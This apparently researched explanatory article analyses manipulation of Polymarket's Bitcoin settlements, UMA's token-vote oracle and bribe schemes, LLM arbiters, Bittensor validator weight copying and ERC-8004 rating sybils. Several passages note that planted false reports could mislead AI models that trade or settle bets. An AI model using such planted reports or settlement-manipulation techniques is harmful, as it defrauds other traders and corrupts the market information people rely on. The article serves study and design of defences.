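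Shared beliefs can make a price harder to push. In Rasooly and Rozzi's simulations, traders who agreed with one another were better at undoing a push, because they all saw that the new price was wrong. Copies of one model might likewise return the price to where it was, even if their shared belief was mistaken. A manipulator might therefore do better to influence the belief itself, which would require no trades, for instance by planting a false report that every copy will read.

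Begin and colleagues also told some of the copies to bet against the truth. When nine out of ten did so, the market was right 59.6% of the time, compared with 44% when the copies debated the answer instead. In another test, the misleading copies were given a rule to skip any trade if the price already strongly favoured the other side, and accuracy rose from 58% to 75%. Begin and colleagues describe this as manipulators deterring themselves, but the experimenters supplied the rule, and a manipulator with enough to gain from the price could ignore it.

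Using models from different developers lowered the correlation to 0.40, which makes ten traders equivalent to only about 2.2 independent forecasters. Giving copies of the same model different roles, such as sceptic or subject expert, lowered the correlation between them to 0.44 with no apparent loss of accuracy.

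## Polymarket's five-minute Bitcoin contract

On 12 February 2026, Polymarket began trading a contract in which traders could change the payout as well as the price. It pays $1 if the price of Bitcoin is at least as high at the end of a five-minute period as at the start, and nothing otherwise. A new contract starts every five minutes, day and night. Chainlink's *The DeFi Moment for Prediction Markets* puts total trading in Polymarket's five- and fifteen-minute cryptocurrency contracts at more than $7 billion.

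Chainlink runs the oracle, the system that supplies these contracts with Bitcoin's price. Several firms each calculate an average price across many exchanges, weighted by trading volume. Each operator in Chainlink's network takes the median of these averages, and the network publishes the median of the operators' figures. Until August 2026, Polymarket compared the published prices at two single instants, the start and end of the five minutes.

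Medians protect against a few false reports but not against a change in the real price. If someone pushes up the price on Binance, the largest Bitcoin exchange, other traders buy on exchanges where Bitcoin is still cheaper, and the price quickly rises there too. The oracle then accurately reports a price that someone has just moved. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) investigated whether traders were doing this.

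### A small push for a large payout

A trader who moved LIBOR gained in proportion to the change. The Bitcoin contract pays either a dollar or nothing, so a tiny change in Bitcoin's price can determine whether a trader gets the dollar. Such changes often matter, because Bitcoin moved by less than 0.066% in half of the five-minute periods.

Suppose a trader holds 9,000 "up" shares, and Bitcoin is 2 basis points below its starting price with a few seconds left. The trader buys $1.7 million of Bitcoin, which lifts the price by 4 basis points. If the trader pays 2 basis points too much on average and later sells at the original price, the trader loses $340 plus fees on the Bitcoin, but the shares pay $9,000 instead of nothing.

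In practice, the push has to clear the starting price by some margin, because the Binance and Chainlink prices differ slightly. In the contracts that Dai and colleagues checked, the two prices implied different winners about 15% of the time.

### Who pays in the model

Dai and colleagues built a model to work out who bears the cost. In it, someone buys a bet on "up" for 50 cents. An order to buy or sell the asset then arrives, followed by a last order just before settlement. Occasionally the buyer is a manipulator who can place that last order. If the price has risen, the manipulator does nothing. If it has fallen, they buy the asset to push the price back up.

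Dealers in the asset know that some late purchases are meant to push up the price, so they raise it less. This hurts ordinary holders of the bet even when no manipulator is present. In the model's main example, 30% of ordinary orders for the asset come from traders who know its true value. Without manipulators, a sale followed by a purchase would return the price exactly to its starting point and give the bet a 50% chance of paying. Because dealers suspect manipulation, the price ends just below that point, and the chance is only 37%. Averaged over all sequences of orders, an ordinary buyer's chance of being paid falls from 50% to 47%, but the bet still costs 50 cents.

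The market maker, who sells the bet, loses money to manipulators but makes more from everyone else. In the example, manipulators are about 4% of buyers and win 69% of the time. Across all buyers, the bet pays an average of 48 cents, so the market maker keeps 2 cents of the 50-cent price. Competition can't lower the price to 48 cents, because the "down" bet would then cost 48 cents too, and anyone could buy both for 96 cents and be sure of getting a dollar.

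In this example, the market maker gets about 73 cents of every dollar that ordinary buyers lose, and the manipulator keeps 7. The other 20 cents cover the cost of pushing the price.

### Trading in the last ten seconds

To look for manipulation, Dai and colleagues compared Bitcoin trading on Binance in the contract's first eight weeks with trading between July and early October 2025, before Polymarket offered contracts of this kind. They measured order flow, the gap between the dollar value of purchases and sales by traders who accepted existing offers. Order flow in the last ten seconds, relative to the rest of the five minutes, was 50% higher than in the earlier period, and price movements were 15% larger. About a tenth of the price movement in those last ten seconds reversed within the next ten, as one would expect if the trades did not reflect news. The earlier period showed no such reversal.

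The increase was much larger when the bet was still undecided. In about 6% of contracts, Polymarket's price implied a 40–60% chance for each side with ten seconds left. Relative to earlier trading, final order flow in these contracts was about 3.9 times as high as in the others, and about a quarter of the price movement reversed. A general change in how people trade Bitcoin would be unlikely to follow Polymarket's odds so closely.

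Dai and colleagues then classified each five-minute period, which they call a cycle, by dividing the order flow in its last ten seconds by the typical order flow in a ten-second interval earlier in the cycle. They labelled the top tenth "manipulated". These were the 1,613 cycles, out of 16,073, with a ratio of at least 16.11. The measure doesn't use the odds or the result, so it doesn't favour cycles with surprising outcomes. But there would be a top tenth even if nobody manipulated anything, and some late surges are probably reactions to news.

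When Polymarket gave one side a 90–100% chance and the push ran against it, that side lost 34% of the time, compared with 1% in normal cycles. This shows that large late trades can change the result, whatever the traders' motives. When the favourite had a 90–100% chance, 304 pushes ran against it and 300 with it. Trades unrelated to the bet would produce a similar split, although some of the pushes with the favourite may have come from manipulators protecting a winning position.

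### The winning wallets

Every Polymarket trade is on a public blockchain, so Dai and colleagues could calculate the profit of each wallet, or trading account. They called a wallet a manipulator if it traded in at least five manipulated cycles and made at least $2,000 in them overall. They identified market makers by their trading behaviour and counted all other wallets as retail or other.

| Group | Wallets | Profit in manipulated cycles | Profit in normal cycles |
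|---|---|---|---|
| "Manipulators" | 821 | $8.2 million | $0.1 million |
| Market makers | 227 | −$0.6 million | $3.1 million |
| Retail and others | 242,107 | −$7.6 million | −$3.2 million |

Retail traders' losses in manipulated cycles went almost entirely to the 821 wallets. Market makers limited their losses by withdrawing offers from undecided contracts near the end. They made money in normal cycles, as the model predicts, but this may just be their usual profit from buying at slightly lower prices than they sell at.

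The label "manipulator" is based on a wallet's profits, not on evidence of what its owner did or intended. The Binance data give the price, size and direction of each trade but don't identify the trader, so they cannot show that the people who won the bets also pushed the price. The profit figures also exclude Polymarket's fees and the cost of trading Bitcoin. The group made an average of $5,096 per manipulated cycle, about 0.3% of the average push of $1.7 million. If its members made the pushes, they profited overall only if buying and reselling the Bitcoin cost less than that.

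Selecting wallets by profit also picks out lucky ones. Suppose 10,000 wallets each make 100 fair bets, winning or losing $100 each time. About 280 of them will finish at least $2,000 ahead by luck, with combined winnings of more than $560,000. The 821 wallets roughly broke even in normal cycles, which Dai and colleagues take as a sign that their profits came from manipulation. But wallets that were merely lucky in the manipulated cycles would also tend to break even in normal ones.

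### The hedging explanation

A market maker who has sold many "up" shares loses if Bitcoin rises, and can offset this risk by buying Bitcoin. These purchases could push the price above its starting point even if no one intends to manipulate it.

Dai and colleagues reply that a share's value barely responds to Bitcoin's price when the result is almost certain, so market makers had little to hedge in the cycles where pushes overturned strong favourites. The timing doesn't fit hedging either. Before upward pushes, market makers' exposure grew steadily throughout the cycle, but the Bitcoin purchases came almost entirely at the end. By then the market makers had sold a net of about 1,350 "up" shares, so they could lose at most about $1,350, which hardly justifies hedging with a $1.7 million trade.

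The size of the pushes is weaker evidence against hedging than it seems. Bitcoin typically moves about 2 basis points in the last ten seconds, so at even odds a one-basis-point change in its price alters a share's value by about 20 cents. Fully offsetting that risk on 1,350 shares would take about $2.7 million of Bitcoin. A program following the standard hedging formula could therefore place orders as large as the observed pushes. The hedge would be poor value, since trading costs of just one basis point each way would come to $540. Manipulation remains the more likely explanation for most of the pushes, but hedging may account for some of those made near even odds.

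### Averaging the price over a minute

On 7 August 2026, Polymarket stopped using the price at a single instant. From 14 August, the five-minute contract compared the average price over the 60 seconds before the start with the average over the last 60 seconds. A push in the last ten seconds affects only a sixth of that minute:

change in the average = size of the push × 10/60

The 4-basis-point push in the earlier example would now move the settlement price by only about 0.67 basis points. To move it by 4, the trader would have to push Bitcoin up by 24 basis points for ten seconds. If the price rises in proportion to the amount bought, this takes six times as much Bitcoin at six times the average overpayment, so the loss grows from $340 to $12,240, more than the shares pay. Holding the price up by 4 basis points for the whole minute might cost less, but it would give other traders more time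 to sell.

Dai and colleagues compared the 79 days before the change with the 79 days from 14 August. They used the same ratio of 16.11 to identify manipulated cycles in both periods.

| Favourite's chance | Single price: loses when pushed against | Single price: loses in normal cycles | Average: loses when pushed against | Average: loses in normal cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 66.3% | 40.4% | 23.5% | 46.3% |
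| 60–70% | 58.8% | 32.2% | 16.0% | 32.9% |
| 70–80% | 49.4% | 18.5% | 22.5% | 24.4% |
| 80–90% | 49.2% | 10.2% | 12.0% | 13.2% |
| 90–100% | 27.1% | 0.7% | 2.5% | 2.0% |

The odds are measured with ten seconds left under the old rule and 60 seconds left under the new one, when the price that decided the contract began to form. After the change, late pushes no longer helped the underdog, and the extra order flow in undecided contracts disappeared. Some trading moved to earlier in the final minute, but it was not concentrated in undecided contracts, so there is little sign that manipulators started pushing sooner.

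Profits fell even more sharply. Using the same test, Dai and colleagues identified 921 wallets that together had made $7.4 million on manipulated cycles in the 79 days before the change. Only 323 of them traded in the later period, making a total of about $8,000 on such cycles.

Part of this fall would have happened anyway, because a group chosen for its past winnings includes lucky traders whose luck will not last. A fairer test would be to choose the winners from the first half of the period before the rule change and check whether they kept winning in the second half.

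Another result in the study gives a rough idea of how much selection matters. Dai and colleagues redefined a push to cover the whole final minute and looked for winners again. They found 184 wallets with $1.1 million of profit in the cycles with the largest pushes, and noted that selection guaranteed a positive figure. These wallets also did well in normal cycles, so they probably weren't manipulating prices. If selection produces about $1.1 million in a similar number of cycles, it is unlikely to explain most of the $7.4 million, even allowing for a fall of about a third in trading per contract.

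The evidence from order flow and results is stronger, since it doesn't depend on choosing winners. But Polymarket changed the rule for its fifteen-minute and four-hour contracts at the same time, so no similar contract remained under the old rule for comparison. Publicity may also have discouraged manipulators. According to Allium, a blockchain data company, Bloomberg reported on the study on 15 July, about three weeks before the change.

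The comparison also doesn't rule out hedging, because under the new rule most of the average is already fixed by the last ten seconds, so market makers have much less reason to hedge then. The new rule is useful whatever the purpose of late trades, because it stops them from deciding the bet.

### Longer contracts

Bitcoin usually moves further in fifteen minutes than in five, so fewer fifteen-minute contracts end close enough to the starting price for a small push to matter. In the model, a push can change the result only if earlier purchases and sales almost balance. If 30% of orders are informed, the chance of this is about 26% after five orders and 10% after fifteen. The manipulator's expected profit falls in the same proportion.

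Polymarket's fifteen-minute contract began trading in October 2025, four months before the five-minute one. During those months, order flow in the ten seconds before settlement rose by only 7%, and there was no additional price reversal. Even in undecided contracts, final order flow was only about 27% higher than in the others.

The model explains why close finishes are rarer in longer contracts, but not why manipulators would ignore the ones that occur. With ten seconds left and Bitcoin at its starting price, a fifteen-minute contract is as easy to manipulate as a five-minute one. Manipulators may have started exploiting close finishes in the fifteen-minute contract after the five-minute contract began trading. When the two contracts settled together and only the fifteen-minute one was undecided, final order flow was about three times as high as when both were already decided, and more of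 the price movement reversed. This result comes from only 132 cycles, but it suggests that traders may have learned the technique on the shorter contract and applied it to the longer one.

Longer contracts give manipulators fewer opportunities, and settling on an average price makes each opportunity less valuable. CME Group, a large American exchange operator, settles its hourly yes-or-no contracts on the average price over the last 30 or 60 seconds. Nasdaq's yes-or-no options on its index of 100 large companies run for at least a week and settle on prices from the closing auction, which combines many traders' orders.

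## Token holders who vote on how bets are settled

Averaging made Polymarket's Bitcoin contract safer, but many Polymarket contracts have no price to average. Someone has to judge whether two governments have reached an agreement, or whether a president's jacket and trousers count as a suit. Polymarket leaves contested judgements to UMA, an oracle whose token holders vote on the answer. Anyone can buy the tokens, including people who have bet on the result.

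### From proposal to payout

Polymarket describes the steps as follows:

1. A proposer puts down a bond, typically $750, and names an outcome.
2. Anyone who disagrees has about two hours to put down an equal bond. If nobody does, the outcome becomes final.
3. A first objection leads to a new proposal. If someone objects to that one too, the question goes to a vote.
4. UMA's token holders debate the evidence for a day or two on Discord, a chat service, and then vote for about 48 hours.

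To vote, holders must stake their tokens, or lock them up as a deposit, and each staked token carries one vote. According to UMA, voters spend the first 24 hours submitting scrambled ballots that nobody else can read, and the next 24 hours revealing them. An answer needs 65% of the vote, and if none reaches that level, the holders vote again. Besides yes and no, they can choose an even split or "too early", which keeps the market open.

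UMA pays people for staking. It also takes 0.1% of the stake of anyone who votes for a losing answer or fails to vote, according to PolymarketGuide, an independent handbook. The winning voters share the forfeited tokens.

### Predicting the other voters

UMA has no independent record of the correct answer, so it counts a vote as wrong if it differs from the winning answer. Suppose a voter believes the true answer is no but thinks yes has a 70% chance of winning. Voting honestly then carries a 70% chance of incurring the penalty, compared with 30% for voting dishonestly.

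The usual defence of such votes relies on a Schelling point, an answer that people choose because they expect others to choose it too. If voters cannot coordinate, the truth may be the only answer obvious enough for them all to choose. This is plausible for a football score, but less so for a question that people have already paid to dispute twice. Rahman, Al-Chami and Clark (2025), in *SoK*, compare the vote to Keynes' beauty contest, in which judges pick the face they expect the other judges to pick. As in peer grading, voters can also all settle on an answer unrelated to the facts.

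Voters may follow the platform's statements instead of their own reading of the evidence, as in a $12 million Polymarket market on whether Donald Trump would talk to Xi Jinping in March 2026. Trump had told reporters that they had spoken, but Chinese state media never confirmed it. Devor (2026) reports in *Polymarket's Most Contentious Debates Are Being Decided by Anonymous Crypto Votes* that a voter with about a tenth of the vote announced a "yes" on Discord, and the price of "yes" climbed as high as 96.5 cents without any fresh news. Polymarket then declared that there was no consensus of credible reporting. Dozens of voters switched, and the market settled as "no".

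According to PolymarketGuide's *Developing an Oracle Philosophy*, UMA also tends to treat a market's price as a proxy for how people think the market should resolve. But near the end of a disputed market, traders are trying to predict the vote. Someone who pushes the price, like the manipulators in the earlier experiments, might therefore change the payout as well.

### A bribe that costs nothing if it succeeds

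In the 2015 blog post *The P + epsilon Attack*, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, described a way to corrupt such a vote for free. Suppose voters earn 10 for voting with the majority and nothing otherwise. A briber promises to pay 11 to anyone who votes for the false answer, but only if the true answer wins.

| Voter's choice | True answer wins | False answer wins |
|---|---|---|
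| Vote for the truth | 10 | 0 |
| Vote for the falsehood, no bribe | 0 | 10 |
| Vote for the falsehood, with the bribe | **11** | **10** |

The bribe makes the false vote pay more whichever answer wins. The briber owes money only if enough voters stay honest for the truth to win, so if the bribe leads everyone to vote for the falsehood, the briber pays nothing. Voters have to believe the promise, but an automated contract that holds the money can assure them that the briber will keep it.

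UMA's small penalties would make the promise cheap. At 51 cents a token, the price Devor gives for May 2026, a voter with 10,000 tokens loses about $5 by voting with the minority. The voter also misses out on a share of the other losers' penalties, worth less than $3 when the winners have at least 65% of the vote. A promise of $10 would cover both losses. At that rate, the briber would need to set aside at most $20,000 if 20 million tokens were voting.

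UMA hides ballots for only a day, after which voters reveal them. According to Asianet Newsable's *How UMA Turns Game Theory Into Data Integrity*, UMA relies on this secrecy to stop a briber from verifying votes, but a contract could wait for the reveal and then pay. Secrecy does stop voters from copying each other's ballots, though they can still announce their intentions on Discord.

### Voters who hold the bet

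The reported complaints about UMA are mostly about voters who have bet on the outcome themselves, and so have a reason to vote dishonestly without being bribed. A holder of 5 million tokens, worth about $2.6 million, would lose at most about $3,900 in penalties and missed rewards by voting with the minority. If this holder also has a bet that pays $100,000 on yes, a dishonest yes vote is worthwhile if it raises the chance of yes by at least four percentage points. A holder with a quarter of the vote could easily do that.

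The main deterrent is the value of the tokens. If a bad decision lowered their price by 1%, this holder would lose another $25,500. A voter with 10,000 tokens would lose only $51, but would also be unlikely to change the result.

Devor describes a random sample of 50 markets that UMA's voters had settled. In 36 of them, some voters held bets on the outcome, and all of them voted in line with their bets. This is weaker evidence of dishonesty than it sounds, since someone who thinks the answer is yes will bet on yes and vote for it. UMA's founder, Hart Lambur, told Devor that the conflicted votes had not changed any of the outcomes.

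*Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (Chepkova, 2026) reports that the *Wall Street Journal* found a voter with a stake in the outcome in only about a fifth of disputes and linked at least 60% of active voters to Polymarket accounts. One of these voters, whom a voters' group had expelled, admitted that he regularly voted on markets he had bet on and argued that people without bets know too little to judge. His argument has some merit, because a 0.1% penalty gives a small voter little reason to study the evidence.

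### The price of a majority

An outsider facing 20 million honest votes would need about 37 million tokens to reach 65% of the vote. At 51 cents each, those tokens would cost $19 million. The actual cost would probably be much higher, because 37 million is about two fifths of all UMA tokens and buying that many would raise the price. A few existing holders could avoid this expense by acting together, since Rahman and colleagues found that the 13 largest wallets held more than 65% of the vote.

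Individual markets can be much larger. *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (Dina, 2026) describes a dispute over whether an interim agreement counted as permanent peace. But the $345 million is trading volume, which counts a share every time it changes hands, so it greatly overstates what an attacker could win.

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle Is Not Enough*, used a better measure, the value of the bets still open when someone challenged a proposal. They compared it with the stake needed to control the vote:

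attack is unprofitable if 65% × value of all staked tokens ≥ possible gain

Of 3,029 challenged markets, 24 failed this test. The value of open bets overstates an attacker's gain, because the attacker profits only from shares bought cheaply beforehand. But the test also assumes that attackers lose their whole stake. Under UMA's rules, a successful attacker keeps the stake, earns a reward for voting with the majority, and can sell the tokens afterwards. The attack then costs only the fall in the tokens' price, so the markets that passed the test are not necessarily safe.

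### The Ukraine minerals market

In March 2025, a betting market on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States before April had about $7 million in trading volume. Someone proposed settling it as yes before there was any qualifying agreement. Others challenged the proposal, but UMA's voters approved it. The two governments did not sign a deal until 30 April.

Reports at the time blamed one large holder, who was said to have cast about 5 million tokens, a quarter of the vote. Jakobson took this view in *Polymarket’s $7M Ukraine Mineral Deal Debacle Traced to Oracle Whale* ("whale" is slang for a large holder). Other users said the decisive voters were instead large holders who took part in almost every dispute and had no bets on this one. According to these users, the voters ignored a clarification from Polymarket because they expected the majority to vote yes and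 didn't want to pay the penalty.

Polymarket called the episode unprecedented but refused refunds, saying the market had not malfunctioned. CoinDesk's *Polymarket, UMA Communities Lock Horns After $7M Ukraine Bet Resolves* reports that Polymarket defended the voting process. In another dispute, Polymarket had refunded traders after announcing that UMA's voters had got the answer wrong.

The public record shows that there was no qualifying agreement, and the blockchain shows how each wallet voted. If the large holder had a quarter of the vote, winning still required at least another 40 percentage points from other voters, more than half of the remaining votes. The blockchain doesn't show whether those voters colluded with the holder, followed the holder's lead or expected yes to win anyway. It also can't rule out that a voter held bets through an unrelated wallet.

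The two accounts are compatible, because other voters may infer from a large holder's known position which side is likely to win. Rahman and colleagues cite this market as one where voters may have been afraid to vote for the truth. If the rival account is right, UMA has a harder problem than one corrupt holder, because voters with no stake in the bet produced a false answer by following their incentives.

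### How often disputes happen

Few proposals are disputed. *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I* (Nechepurenko, 2026) counted 1,604 disputes among 159,447 proposals on Polymarket, or 1%. *Unlocking the Forecasting Economy* (Jia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) later counted 4,334 among 2,123,464, or 0.2%. Many disputes end without a vote, because the first dispute only leads to a new proposal.

Most disputes that reach a vote look routine. Liu and colleagues examined 3,323 past votes and found that 54% ended in "too early", which usually means the proposer acted too soon. "Too early" would have been the correct answer in the Ukraine market.

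However, disputes tend to involve a lot of money. A Bloomberg analysis counted 230 contested contracts in April 2026, with more than $1 billion of trading, according to Briefs (2026). The dispute count also omits false proposals that nobody challenged. A trader who expects the voters to get the answer wrong has no reason to risk $750 on an objection, however strong the evidence.

### Changes to the rules

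In August 2025, UMA introduced a new version of its oracle for Polymarket that lets only approved addresses propose outcomes, although anyone may still object, according to The Block's *UMA’s oracle update to limit Polymarket resolution proposals to whitelisted parties*. Polymarket can also adjust the bond, the objection period and the list of proposers. These changes should reduce hasty proposals, but they leave the token vote in place. In December 2026, EconoTimes' *Polymarket Puts Bitcoin (BTC) Contract on Satoshi Wallets Into Final Review* (2026) described another contract that had gone to final review after two challenges.

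Polymarket has also begun to issue more clarifications. These give voters a clear answer to settle on, as the Trump–Xi market showed, but they also shift much of the power to Polymarket, since the vote then does little more than confirm the company's reading. Kalshi, Polymarket's main American rival, decides the outcomes of its markets itself.

Liu and colleagues propose keeping the vote and adding a trusted reviewer who, on appeal, could confiscate the stake behind a false answer and use it to compensate traders. The payout would stand even if the vote was wrong. Before each vote, the system would require enough stake to make an attack unprofitable. If attackers could gain $650,000, for example, voters would have to commit at least $1 million, so whoever controlled 65% of it would risk at least $650,000. At UMA's current penalty rate, that stake would lose only $650, and only if the attack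 failed.

This works only if the question has a definite answer. In 2026, Polymarket ran a contract on whether the company Strategy would sell any Bitcoin by 31 May. Strategy sold 32 bitcoins before the deadline but disclosed the sale on 1 June, as The Defiant's *$85M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale* (2026) reports. The market settled as "no", and traders sued. Liu and colleagues accept that a reviewer could not fairly punish voters for how they read an ambiguous rule.

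### Language models as arbiters

A language model has no tokens or bets of its own to protect. In *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026) asked five models to settle 259 disputed Polymarket contracts using only information available before UMA's decision. Each model answered three times, and its majority answer counted.

The best model, DeepSeek V3.1, matched UMA's decision in 89.6% of cases, and the worst, a search version of GPT-4o, in 71.4%. These figures measure agreement with the voters, so a model would score lower for correctly rejecting a false ruling. The researchers also relied on instructions to keep the models from using later information, so a model that found news of the ruling could have repeated it.

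*Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) tested three small or older models on 1,189 questions that Kalshi had settled. Answering no to every question would have been right 59% of the time.

| Method | Share of questions answered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model | All | 82.4% |
| Vote weighted by each model's confidence | All | 83.4% |
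| Debate between the models | All | About 76% |
| Only unanimous, confident answers | 47% | 97.9% |

Voting added little because the models tended to make the same mistakes. Their errors had correlations between 0.53 and 0.69. By the formula used earlier for copies of Llama, three models with a correlation of 0.6 are equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. Debate made the results worse because confidently wrong models led others to change correct answers.

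Kota suggests letting models settle the unanimous cases and sending the rest to people. That would save a lot of routine work, and today's much stronger models could probably handle a larger share. But the disputes most likely to tempt a manipulator would often still go to human judges. Planted reports could also mislead models that settle bets, just as they could mislead models that trade.

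## Open networks that score AI agents: Bittensor and ERC-8004

UMA's voters settle questions that usually have a correct answer. Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays for AI services, uses a similar stake-weighted vote to judge how good each service is. ERC-8004 is a standard for registering AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) on blockchains. It lets almost any account rate an agent and counts every rating equally.

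Bittensor consists of many separate markets called subnets, each for one kind of work, such as answering prompts or storing files. *Miners* do the work, and *validators* test and score them. The network splits its payments, made in its own token, TAO, equally between the two groups. A validator's influence depends on its stake, the tokens that it and its backers have locked up.

### How Bittensor combines the scores

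Each validator divides a total score of 1 among the miners. Bittensor's *Yuma Consensus* sets out what the network does next:

1. For each miner, it finds the highest score that validators with at least half the stake support, meaning that they gave that score or a higher one. This stake-weighted median is the consensus.
2. It cuts any higher score down to the consensus.
3. It pays miners in proportion to their remaining scores, weighted by stake.
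4. It gives each validator a share in every miner, based on the validator's stake and score, and pays the validator according to what those miners earn.

The shares in step 4 are normally a moving average over many rounds. For a single round, if the network applies its full penalty for high scores, the formulas reduce to something simpler:

validator's pay = constant × stake × (1 − total cut from its scores)

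Because a validator's scores must add up to 1, scoring one miner too low means scoring another too high. A validator therefore earns less the further its scores are from the consensus.

Suppose five validators score two miners, A and B. The fifth validator secretly owns miner B.

| Validator | Stake | Score for A | Score for B | Total after cuts | Share of pay ÷ share of stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
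| First | 30% | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 1.08 |
| Second | 25% | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.95 | 1.02 |
| Third | 20% | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.95 | 1.02 |
| Fourth | 15% | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 1.08 |
| Fifth | 10% | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.50 | **0.54** |

The consensus is 0.60 for A, because validators with 65% of the stake gave A at least that much and validators with only 20% gave it more. It is 0.40 for B by the same method. The network cuts the fifth validator's 0.90 for B to 0.40, and B receives 42.0% of the miners' pay.

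If the fifth validator had agreed with the consensus, B would have received 39.9%. The lie gains the owner about 2 percentage points of the miners' pay but loses nearly 5 points of the validators' pay, an equally large pool. Under a stake-weighted average without cuts, the same lie would have gained 5 points and lost nothing. The cuts don't remove all of the gain because the network doesn't raise scores that are too low, so the 0.10 still counts against A.

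Bittensor's developers argue that their network needs a rule like this because it cannot check quality directly. A data storage network can use cryptographic proofs to check that a file is still stored, but no such proof exists for the quality of a piece of writing. Validators also test miners on different tasks, so honest validators will sometimes disagree. As in Lambert and colleagues' wagering pool, an owner who splits a stake between sybils that give the same scores receives the same total pay.

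The defence assumes that honest validators hold most of the stake. *Stake-Based Consensus for Utility Scoring* (Luus, Steeves and colleagues, 2023) simulated an earlier version of the rule that used averages instead of the median. An honest group with at least 60% of the stake and at least 75% of the useful work kept its share of the stake, however the other side voted. The paper acknowledges that a coalition with 40% of the stake and 25% of the useful work might be able to attack the network.

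### Copying instead of testing

Suppose the fourth validator in the example tested nothing and submitted the previous round's consensus. It would still earn about 5% more per token than the second and third validators, who ran the tests and made small, honest errors in opposite directions. The previous median is usually closer to the next consensus than any one validator's test results are, so copying it pays better even before counting the cost of testing.

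*Weight Copying in Bittensor* (2024), a working paper from Opentensor, the foundation that developed the network, proves that a validator earns the most in a single round by reporting the consensus, if the miners' pay stays fixed. According to Bittensor's *The Weight Copying Problem*, many large validators did this and earned more per token than honest ones.

Copying also makes the scores less responsive. The consensus is the highest score that half the stake supports, so if copiers hold more than half the stake and all submit the last consensus, the score cannot change, however much a miner improves.

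The main countermeasure is to encrypt the scores for one or more rounds, so that copiers have only old scores. The working paper proves that copying can then earn less than honest testing, but only by constructing a favourable case in which the right scores switch at random between two possibilities, so a copier is out of date half the time. Bittensor acknowledges that nothing can prevent copying if the miners' rankings hardly change.

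In *Solving the Free-Rider Problem in Bittensor*, Liu, Yu and Steeves (2024) tested the delay on past data from real subnets. They added a simulated copier with 5% of the stake and increased the delay from zero to 5,400 blocks, or fifteen rounds. The copier's pay relative to the median validator's fell by 0% to 11%, depending on the subnet.

That may not be enough to deter copying. A token holder who doesn't want to test miners can lend their stake to an honest validator, who by default keeps 18% of the proceeds and leaves the holder 82%. A copier who started level with the median validator would still receive 89% after the largest fall in the simulation, so copying would still earn more.

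Bittensor has since added other defences. One makes a validator's share in a miner grow faster when the miner's score is low, which rewards validators who spot a good miner before others do. TAO Daily's *TrustedStake Pledges to Fight Weight Copying* quotes a staking company as saying that copiers and honest validators now earn nearly the same return. The company has an interest in saying so, and equal returns would still favour copiers because they avoid the cost of testing.

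Inference Labs' *Proof of Weights* proposes making each validator prove cryptographically that it ran the scoring program. Each proof includes the validator's public key, so another validator cannot reuse it. The proofs would stop copying wherever a program can do the scoring, but they can't show that the program measures quality well.

The working paper suggests peer prediction for work with no right answer, and leaves open the possibility of occasional tests with known answers. The tests look more promising, because validators under peer prediction could still coordinate on an irrelevant feature of the miners' output, as the essay graders did with the first word.

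### Who controls the stake

Lui and Sun (2025), in *Bittensor Protocol*, examined 6.7 million daily records from 121,567 wallets in all 64 subnets, covering March 2023 to February 2025. Both work at FLock.io, another company in decentralised AI. In the median subnet, the richest 1% of wallets held 90% of the stake and received 24% of the rewards. In more than half the subnets, fewer than 1% of wallets together held a majority of the stake, which would be enough to set the consensus.

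The share of wallets overstates the concentration a little, because most wallets belong to miners, who don't need stake. Among validators alone, the top 1% held 66% of the stake in the median subnet. A large validator may also be voting with tokens that belong to many backers, who could withdraw them. But one person can own several wallets, so the number of people needed for a majority could be smaller than the number of wallets.

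Lui and Sun also measured how strongly rewards correlated with stake and with quality. A correlation of 1 means that two quantities rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means that they are unrelated.

| | Correlation of reward with stake | Correlation of reward with "quality" |
|---|---|---|
| Validators | 0.80 to 0.95 | About 0.50 |
| Miners | 0.50 to 0.80 | 0.10 to 0.30 |

They conclude that the network rewards wealth more than good work. However, the formula is designed to make validators' rewards correlate highly with their stake. The quality measure is also weak because it measures how closely a validator agrees with the consensus, so a validator that copied the consensus perfectly would get the highest score.

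The result for miners is more surprising, because a miner's own stake doesn't appear in the formula for its pay. Lui and Sun take the correlation to mean that stake drives miners' earnings, but higher earnings could also lead to higher stake if successful miners keep the tokens they earn. The weak link between miners' pay and their scores is harder to dismiss, although those scores also come from validators. The data end the day before an upgrade that changed how the network divides rewards among subnets, so today's figures may differ.

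To make a takeover harder, Lui and Sun propose capping the stake counted for each wallet at the 88th percentile. In their data, this raises the share of wallets needed for a majority from 1–2% to about 20%. But the calculation assumes that large holders would not respond to the cap. Someone with fifty times the limit could divide their tokens among fifty wallets and recover all their influence. The cap would remove Bittensor's protection against sybils, which are multiple wallets controlled by one person.

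### A registry where anyone can leave a rating

ERC-8004 went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026. It gives AI agents a public identity and a record of feedback, so an agent looking for a service can check an unfamiliar provider's reputation before paying. The standard also describes a registry for independent checks of an agent's work, but nobody had deployed one on the main blockchains by May.

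A reviewer submits a number and up to two labels, such as "quality" or "uptime". Anyone can rate an agent except its owner and authorised operators, who can get around this by opening another account. A built-in function returns the plain average of the ratings from the reviewers a user selects. The standard warns that an average over all reviewers is open to sybils (many accounts run by one person), and leaves users or outside services to decide which reviewers to trust.

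*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers every registration and rating on Ethereum and two cheaper blockchains, BNB Smart Chain and Base, up to 13 May 2026. It counts 173,473 registered agents and about 155,000 ratings. Depending on the blockchain, between 3% and 15% of agents had a valid registration file that listed at least one service.

The average would mean little even if every reviewer were honest. Some reviewers use a scale of 0 to 5 and others 0 to 100, sometimes under the same label, and hundreds of entries record an agent's revenue in dollars. The registry accepts almost any number, positive or negative, so one rating can move an average anywhere:

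rating needed = (n + 1) × target − n × current average

where n is the number of existing ratings. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9. A single rating of about −155,000 would bring the average down to zero.

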